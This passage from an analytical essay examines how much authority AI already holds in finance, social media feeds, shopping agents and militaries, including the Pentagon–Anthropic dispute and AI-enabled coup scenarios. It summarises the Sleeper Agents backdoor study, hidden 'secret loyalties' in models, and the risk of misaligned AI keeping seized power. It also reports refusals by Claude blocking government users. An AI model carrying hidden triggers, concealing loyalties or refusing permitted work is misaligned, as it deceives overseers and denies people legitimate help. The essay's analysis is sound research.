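### Does Aladdin have delegated authority?

Aladdin is a software platform owned by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It tracks an investor's holdings, estimates how they would perform if, say, interest rates rose, checks trades against the investor's own rules, and helps carry them out. BlackRock uses it and also sells it to other investors, including competitors. *BlackRock's Black Box* (Henderson and Walker, 2020), a Financial Times investigation, found $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform from only about a third of its 240 clients. BlackRock itself managed about a third as much.

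Aladdin does not control the $21.6 trillion. Its risk estimates belong on the lowest rung of the ladder, because a fund manager who learns that a portfolio would lose 12% in a recession can still keep it. Aladdin can stop a trade that breaks a client's rules, but the client chose those rules. Most of its risk analysis uses conventional statistics, not the kind of AI that could replace a fund manager's judgement.

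Authority could still pass to the platform, depending on how clients use it. If a fund's board fixes a loss limit and uses Aladdin's estimate of $\sigma$, a change in that estimate can force the fund to sell, as in the formula above. The people who adjusted the model would then have changed the fund's investments without giving any advice. Hundreds of funds in this position could move a market, though a single fund would have little effect.

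A client might also find it hard to leave Aladdin. Moving years of records and retraining staff can take a long time, and an investor that has closed its own risk department has nothing to compare Aladdin's numbers with. A client can depend on Aladdin in this way without delegating decisions to it, but the dependence makes later delegation much harder to reverse.

Researchers could measure Aladdin's authority by counting how often, over a year, clients sold assets when its risk estimates exceeded their limits, and how often they questioned the estimate or changed the limit. If clients nearly always sold, Aladdin's estimates would in practice determine how much risk they took. BlackRock and its clients have the necessary records, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat Aladdin as a pivotal supplier and not as an example of authority already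 lost to AI.

### How platforms decide what people see

Platforms have delegated more of their main decision than financial firms have. No employee approves the order of posts in a person's feed, which software works out afresh each time someone opens the app. A typical ranking system predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, and adds these predictions together:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

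Here $P(a)$ is the chance that the user takes action $a$, such as liking the post or replying to it, and $w_a$ is the weight the platform gives that action. When Twitter, now X, published parts of its code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes.

The choice of weights strongly affects which posts rank highest. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while a political insult has a 2% chance of each. On these two actions alone, the photo scores 0.06 and the insult scores 0.28, even though five times as many people would like the photo. Other weights count against posts like the insult, including a large penalty for posts that users are likely to report.

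*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 people with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political choices. The algorithm was optimized for a measurable goal that partly differed from what people wanted, as in Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

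Ranking also changes what other people post. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 ranking change that favoured posts with many comments and shares. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is only one party's estimate about itself, but it shows how a platform could affect politics without changing any reader's opinion, because politicians adapt to whatever gets attention.

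Executives and engineers still choose the goals of feed-ranking algorithms and can change them. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that Twitter engineers had multiplied the reach of owner Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts got fewer views than one by President Biden. Because an owner can order such a change overnight, feed ranking is for now a much better example of power concentration than of humans in general losing control. However, nobody could rank billions of posts by hand if the software were removed.

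### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users can show whether ranking affects what they think. The largest came from a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection.

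The change greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms and had large effects on what they saw. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users also saw less uncivil language. But the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation or the other main attitudes they measured.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found much the same in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023). In a sample of about 23,000 users, they reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for one group. None of their eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not change their opinions.

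These results are hard to dismiss because the studies were enormous, and so less likely than small studies to miss effects. But Bagchi and colleagues raised a serious objection to the comparison in a 2024 letter to *Science*, pointing out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that these measures cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The people with the ordinary algorithm may therefore have had an unusually mild version of it.

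Later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved these posts up for some volunteers and down for others.

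People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. That change is small for one person, but it happened in ten days, and the researchers compare it to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The extension worked without X's cooperation, so outsiders could run such tests on platforms that refuse to help.

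Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's algorithm in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they assigned about 5,000 US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The researchers found no effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

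Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. If so, this might also help explain Meta's null results, since those participants had used algorithmic feeds for years before the switch. It would also be a small example of authority that is hard to take back, since the algorithm still influenced what people saw after it was turned off.

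Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can change some attitudes modestly, depending on the platform, the content and the starting point. They don't support Sahoo's stronger claim that algorithms have already changed election results, since none measured an election's outcome. But they could have missed effects that appear only when everybody's feed changes at once, because each participant still lived among friends, journalists and politicians whose feeds stayed the same.

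Sahoo also argues that people may never notice losing control over culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge the loss. This is a good reason not to rely on asking users whether they are happy with their feeds. A randomised experiment can partly avoid this problem, because comparing two groups can reveal a change that neither group has noticed.

### Why half of all new music is only a few per cent of listening

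Measures of how widely AI is used can exaggerate its influence, as the music service Deezer shows. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published in October 2026, Deezer reported that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams.

Even that may overstate how much people listen to AI-generated tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, as when someone uses bots to play their own music and collect royalties. If the tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, people listening to them would account for about 0.3% of all streams.

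AI tracks are cheap to upload, but Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations, so many listeners never get the chance to choose them. The low listening figure therefore partly reflects Deezer's policy and doesn't show that audiences have simply rejected AI music. A service that promoted AI music, perhaps because it cost less in royalties, might have a much higher figure within months, even if musicians and listeners behaved just as before.

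People therefore appear to have lost half of musical culture if we measure AI's share of new songs, but almost nothing if we measure its share of streams. Neither figure shows who decides what gets recommended. At Deezer, people have set a rule that limits the reach of AI music and software enforces it, which is a reassuring use of automation, although the rule protects human musicians only for as long as Deezer chooses to keep it.

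### Agents that choose and buy

Feeds influence what people notice, but until recently people decided for themselves what to buy. Personal agents can take over that decision too. In June 2026, Breeden said that shoppers still mainly used agents for recommendations and completed purchases themselves.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. In September, OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, for customers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts a user connects.

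We can't tell from the 10 million accounts how much purchasing power people have handed over to agents. Some users may have tried Muse once, and others may use it only to check the weather. We would need to know the share of users who connect a payment account, the value of what their agents buy, and how often anyone approves a purchase first. Meta and OpenAI can presumably see much of this data.

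On the ladder, an agent that buys groceries without asking acts subject to later review, since the user can check the receipt and return unwanted items. One that notices an empty fridge and decides to order is closer to setting its own tasks. A user could sensibly choose either to save time. The user can also disconnect the account in a minute and go back to shopping, so this authority is much easier to take back than the authority given to a bank's credit system.

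The effect on everyone else depends on whether millions of agents make the same choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had several AI models shop on a mock website. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models bought it, and different models preferred different positions. Small changes to a product's description could also greatly increase a seller's share of sales. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers at Microsoft found that agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

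Human shoppers also have biases, and sellers have long paid for good shelf positions, but people's biases vary and change slowly. If 10 million households used one model, an update could shift their purchases to different sellers overnight. Sellers would then have good reason to design products and descriptions for the model. Households would still supply the money, but their spending would be a weaker check on firms because firms would respond to what agents select. Both studies used simulated markets and models that are now more than a year old, so the particular biases may be gone, though any shared preference would have a similar effect.

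Agents that manage savings could also cause trouble for banks. If 10 million people's agents each moved $5,000 to get a better interest rate, they would move $50 billion in total, more than the $42 billion that customers withdrew from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, the day before it collapsed. Withdrawals spread over many banks would do less damage than a run on one. But if the agents all reacted to the same rumour about one bank, its managers might have minutes to respond instead of a day.

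Banks can keep some control over outside agents' access to customers' accounts, and the Financial Policy Committee noted that some financial institutions already restrict it. The committee also noted that nobody has settled who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. British financial firms are cautious about letting their own agents start payments, but this gives only partial protection if their customers' agents can start payments from outside. A survey of banks would not count those agents, because the banks did not deploy them.

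## Militaries and security services

Soldiers can restrain a government by refusing its orders, even though they are few. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1% of its workforce. Because governments need soldiers' loyalty, they also adjust what they do before anyone refuses an order. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated armies drawn from the whole population.

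### When soldiers refuse

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Soldiers are more willing to side with unarmed people than with people who are shooting at them, and campaigns did much better when part of the security forces changed sides.

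These figures don't show how much the refusals themselves contributed. Soldiers often change sides because they can see that the government is losing, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. But the data also can't include orders that rulers never gave because they expected troops to disobey. Mass protest has also become less effective for reasons unrelated to automated armies. Chenoweth found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded.

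The check can work without an open mutiny, as it did in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989. About 70,000 people marched against the government. Some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. In *The Collapse* (2014), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte describes how the acting local party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior official in Berlin, for instructions. Krenz promised to call back but didn't in time. Hackenberg ordered the forces onto the defensive, and the march passed peacefully. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later. An automated force with standing orders to disperse the crowd would have carried them out while Hackenberg was waiting for instructions.

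Leipzig was a favourable case because the marchers stayed calm and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. One officer's refusal achieves little if the ruler can find others who will obey, as happened in Beijing that spring. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. The government arrested him, other officers led the troops into the city, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

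### How much of an army would machines have to replace?

A simple example with invented numbers shows why partial automation could matter a great deal. Suppose a ruler has ten units near the capital and needs six of them to hold it. Each unit has a 40% chance of obeying an order to fire on protesters, independently of the others. The chance that at least six obey is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.4)^k(0.6)^{10-k} \approx 17\%$$

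Now suppose the ruler replaces four units with machines that always obey. Only two of the six human units have to join them, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.6^6 - 6(0.4)(0.6)^5 \approx 77\%$$

Once the ruler has six automated units, the human units can no longer block the order by refusing to carry it out, though they could still fight the machines.

Real units' decisions depend on one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect to win. If so, machines visibly guarding the capital could persuade wavering officers that the ruler will survive, and the example understates the machines' effect. But officers might also resent being replaced and act against the ruler while they still can.

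Rulers also need people to watch the population. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with far fewer people, leaving fewer who might leak information or quietly stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with good enough AI might shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government, in which case nobody would have to order soldiers to shoot.

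### AI that helps people choose targets

Most military AI that governments have publicly described supports human decisions. The best-known American system, the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to identify possible targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version of the system that spring. The trade publication DefenseScoop reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users.

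In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which initially offered Google's Gemini to about 3 million military, civilian and contractor staff. The programme is much broader than Maven, but its number of users overstates its importance, because a clerk who drafts a memo with Gemini hands over very little authority.

Less is known about the Chinese military's use of AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Their work doesn't show whether Chinese commanders rely on such systems.

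Decision support can weaken the human check even if a person still fires every weapon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. With Maven, about 20 people could match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That leaves about a hundredth as many people who might object to a target or tell a journalist about it. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

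During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools but said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The value of that assurance depends on how carefully those humans review the AI's output. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Israel's military disputed the account and said the system was a database that analysts checked against other intelligence. If the report is right, the officers were formally on the third rung of the ladder of delegation, where AI acts only after approval, but automation bias and haste had made their approval nearly worthless.

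### Weapons that fire without approval

US policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt because people could not react in time. The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

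The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomous weapons. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones under manual control. A person still chooses the target in most such attacks, but can't call the drone back after the link fails. An army that insisted on keeping that option would lose most of its drones. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure between states.

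An agreement between the largest military powers could reduce that pressure. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements released after the talks recorded that agreement.

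By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put the agreement in writing. A written commitment would still be hard to verify, but it would give officers and diplomats a text to cite. Bessent's wording is also loose enough that an officer who approves a target every 72 seconds would count as "involved".

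### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments have traditionally needed many people to watch the population and use force, and in 2026 a dispute over whether AI could be used for either went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

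In autumn 2025, while negotiating Claude's addition to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use.

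The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

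Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March, and was the first ever applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said they were "very close".

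### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the California case, Judge Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

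The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its refusals had blocked government users more than once. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

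The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, which more easily fits a supplier that openly restricts its own model. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although the legislative record shows that legislators had other threats in mind.

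The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the refusals the government kept citing had occurred at a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, worried about unpredictability in general. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is reasonable for an army, but it applies to every supplier of advanced AI.

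On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

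### Who controls a model after delivery?

The evidence in the California case shows in unusual detail what a supplier can and can't do. The government did not rebut Anthropic's account of how Claude works on military systems. The table shows who decides at each stage.

| Stage | Who decides | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | The Pentagon can test a model and reject it |
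| Terms of use | Both, by contract | Either can walk away, though the Pentagon can also threaten penalties |
| Daily use | The Pentagon | Anthropic cannot see prompts, change the model or switch it off |
| Replacement | Anthropic trains the new model, and the Pentagon approves it | The Pentagon can keep the old one |

Anthropic therefore has the most influence before delivery. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it as it would ordinary software. So the Pentagon can test a supplier's new model before letting it replace the old one, which many commercial customers don't do.

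Testing may not reveal every hidden fault, though. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. There is no evidence that anyone has planted such behaviour in Claude, but the possibility would worry any army that can't train its own models.

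The ban also gave some idea of how hard Claude was to remove. The US Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Pentagon set a deadline of 180 days, and Trump threatened Anthropic with legal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. The deadline doesn't show how long the work takes, and the Pentagon may have been careful because it was at war. But in April, while the dispute continued, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, so the government evidently did not want to do without the company's best models.

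Anthropic's restrictions resembled a soldier's refusal because they would have denied the government help with two kinds of coercion. They were weaker, though, because only a contract enforced them and Anthropic could not have known about a breach. Anthropic was also replaceable, as General Xu was. One company's refusal changes little if a rival sells a similar model on the terms the Pentagon wants.

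There is a serious case against letting a supplier act as a check at all. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few people at one company also decide what a model refuses, whereas in an army thousands of people with different views can each refuse an order. But allowing "all lawful uses" is a problem too, because the government has considerable power over what counts as lawful, and soldiers have sometimes protected people by refusing orders that were legal at the time.

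*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control is always relative to who holds it, and the dispute is a good example. Removing the restrictions would give the Pentagon more control over its AI but could leave citizens with less control over the Pentagon.

### Could a small group seize power with AI?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the strongest argument that AI adoption in a few institutions would be enough to disempower people. It argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and that AI that could do those jobs would remove this need. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, so an AI-enabled coup could succeed without changes to most of the army or the economy.

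They describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In each, the decisive step happens inside an AI company, a government or an army.

- A head of state or general could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Soldiers swear an oath to a constitution in many countries, but a machine obeys whoever its designers chose.
- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty. If one company's model ran in many weapons and offices, a single hidden change could affect them all.
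- A few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer systems or design weapons.

They therefore propose that military AI refuse illegal orders, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that no small group control all of the best systems. The first measure would give military AI something like a soldier's conscience. It would also be a restriction built into the model, and the appeals court counted that kind of restriction against Claude.

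The argument's most obvious weakness as a description of the present is that no army is known to have robots that could hold a capital city. Drones can kill people in a street, but they can't easily search buildings, run a ministry or persuade civil servants to come to work. They also need people to repair and arm them. These limits matter less in a coup than in years of dictatorship, since the plotters might need the machines for only a few days. The plotters would also need many machines with a shared weakness, so an army that bought from several suppliers and kept human units near the capital would be much safer.

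Another objection is that a coup is a sudden seizure of power by people, so a successful one would be power concentration, not gradual disempowerment. But the means for a coup could build up gradually. A government could automate one guard unit or surveillance office at a time, each for sensible reasons of cost or safety, without anyone planning a coup. A later leader would then inherit a force that could carry one out.

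The plotters might not stay in charge, either. In response to *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. This depends on the AI having aims of its own, but a ruler who replaces human soldiers because he distrusts them will find it hard to rely on them to guard against the AI.

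Outsiders could track the danger by finding out which units could hold the capital city, how many of them could use force without a person's approval, and who could change their instructions. Governments keep much of this secret, sometimes for good reasons, so legislators or judges with security clearance would probably have to check.

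## Whether the rest of society can still correct these institutions

Outsiders may still be able to stop a bank, an army or an AI company that has handed its decisions to AI. If they can, the disempowerment is not permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense. For example, a bank might let AI make every loan and still have to stop if a court ordered it to.

The best evidence that society has corrected an institution is a change in what the institution does. A protest outside a bank's headquarters shows that people object to its lending model, but they have corrected the bank only if its lending changes.

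### Slow change and lasting human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can keep control of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. A new AI method has little effect until someone builds products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work. Electricity added little to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them. The essay cites a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

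Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, which would include many pivotal institutions. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

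The essay also answers the argument that anyone who keeps humans involved will be outcompeted. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its licence.

This is good evidence about ordinary industries, but less reassuring about the institutions where narrow adoption would be most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI. They also concede that a company could be so powerful that its carelessness would do enormous damage before it went out of business. And they rely partly on market forces, arguing that AI that people control poorly makes too many errors to be worth using. That safeguard may not prevent gradual disempowerment, which could come from AI that works so well that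 institutions no longer need people.

Recent evidence also weighs against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to AFP. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this isn't quite the test that Narayanan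 and Kapoor had in mind. It still matters here because voters are a weaker check on an institution whose AI can persuade them.

Narayanan defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at the ICML conference in July, but said it holds until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. His team had found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years of new models, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He sees this as one reason AI still mostly works alongside people instead of replacing them. He hopes reliability will keep improving, which would also make automation easier.

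Narayanan agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He thinks people can prevent it through policy and politics, though he expects this to be hard. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether politics will prevent it.

### Conflict and resistance

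Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment go wrong by counting only the feedback that makes each loss of influence lead more easily to the next, and leaving out people's ability to notice what is happening, organise and push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

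Resistance could come before advanced AI does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

The history is less encouraging than Jedlička's argument. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Parliament made it a capital crime in 1812, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The Machine Breakers* (1952) puts the number of troops deployed against the Luddites at 12,000. Jedlička also points out that unrest that a government suppresses can strengthen the existing order for decades. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would also have good reason to defend an industry that pays them. Jedlička makes a convincing case that a smooth, unopposed slide is unlikely, but doesn't show that the opposition would win.

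The other part of this critique is that Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and welfare systems, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and in different ways, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that ends up global. A country that moved slowly could show its neighbours that another arrangement was possible, but it might also fall behind them economically or militarily and have to follow.

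### Are a few institutions easier to regulate?

If the danger lies in only a few institutions, governments know which ones to watch. A regulator with 300 inspectors could send 30 to each of ten institutions. If it had to cover all six million US firms with employees, each inspector would be responsible for 20,000. A few institutions can also negotiate rules with a government much faster than a whole economy can.

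In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn against relying on a single point of control. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify unusual government powers. If a government tries to prevent misuse by restricting what a few AI companies can release, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat the whole policy, and openly available models were already only months behind those companies' models. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across hospitals, power grids, laboratories and anyone else who might be attacked.

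The availability of other models is a strong objection to rules against misuse, but a weaker one to rules against gradual disempowerment. A criminal denied one model can use another, but a law about who may approve an attack still binds an army even if somebody has published a similar model online. Such laws aim to control who makes decisions inside known institutions, which can't easily move or hide.

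Their doubts about government apply in both cases. They say American policymaking has so many veto points and procedures that officials turn to executive orders instead. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which most sides in the debate support. They also worry about giving governments more power over AI companies, and cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a warning. Governments have sometimes had to scale back such powers. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back.

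Regulators also need to be able to trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where safety rules have lagged even though a few companies dominate. Investigators can usually find out why a car's brakes failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers may still disagree ten years later about whether a ranking algorithm made a country slightly angrier. Harm from AI that decides who gets credit or what a government minister reads may be similarly hard to trace, however few institutions use it.

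### How companies, culture and governments reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and resist, perhaps by using laws and public opinion to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on persuading the public. If that works, the companies earn more and can spend more on both.

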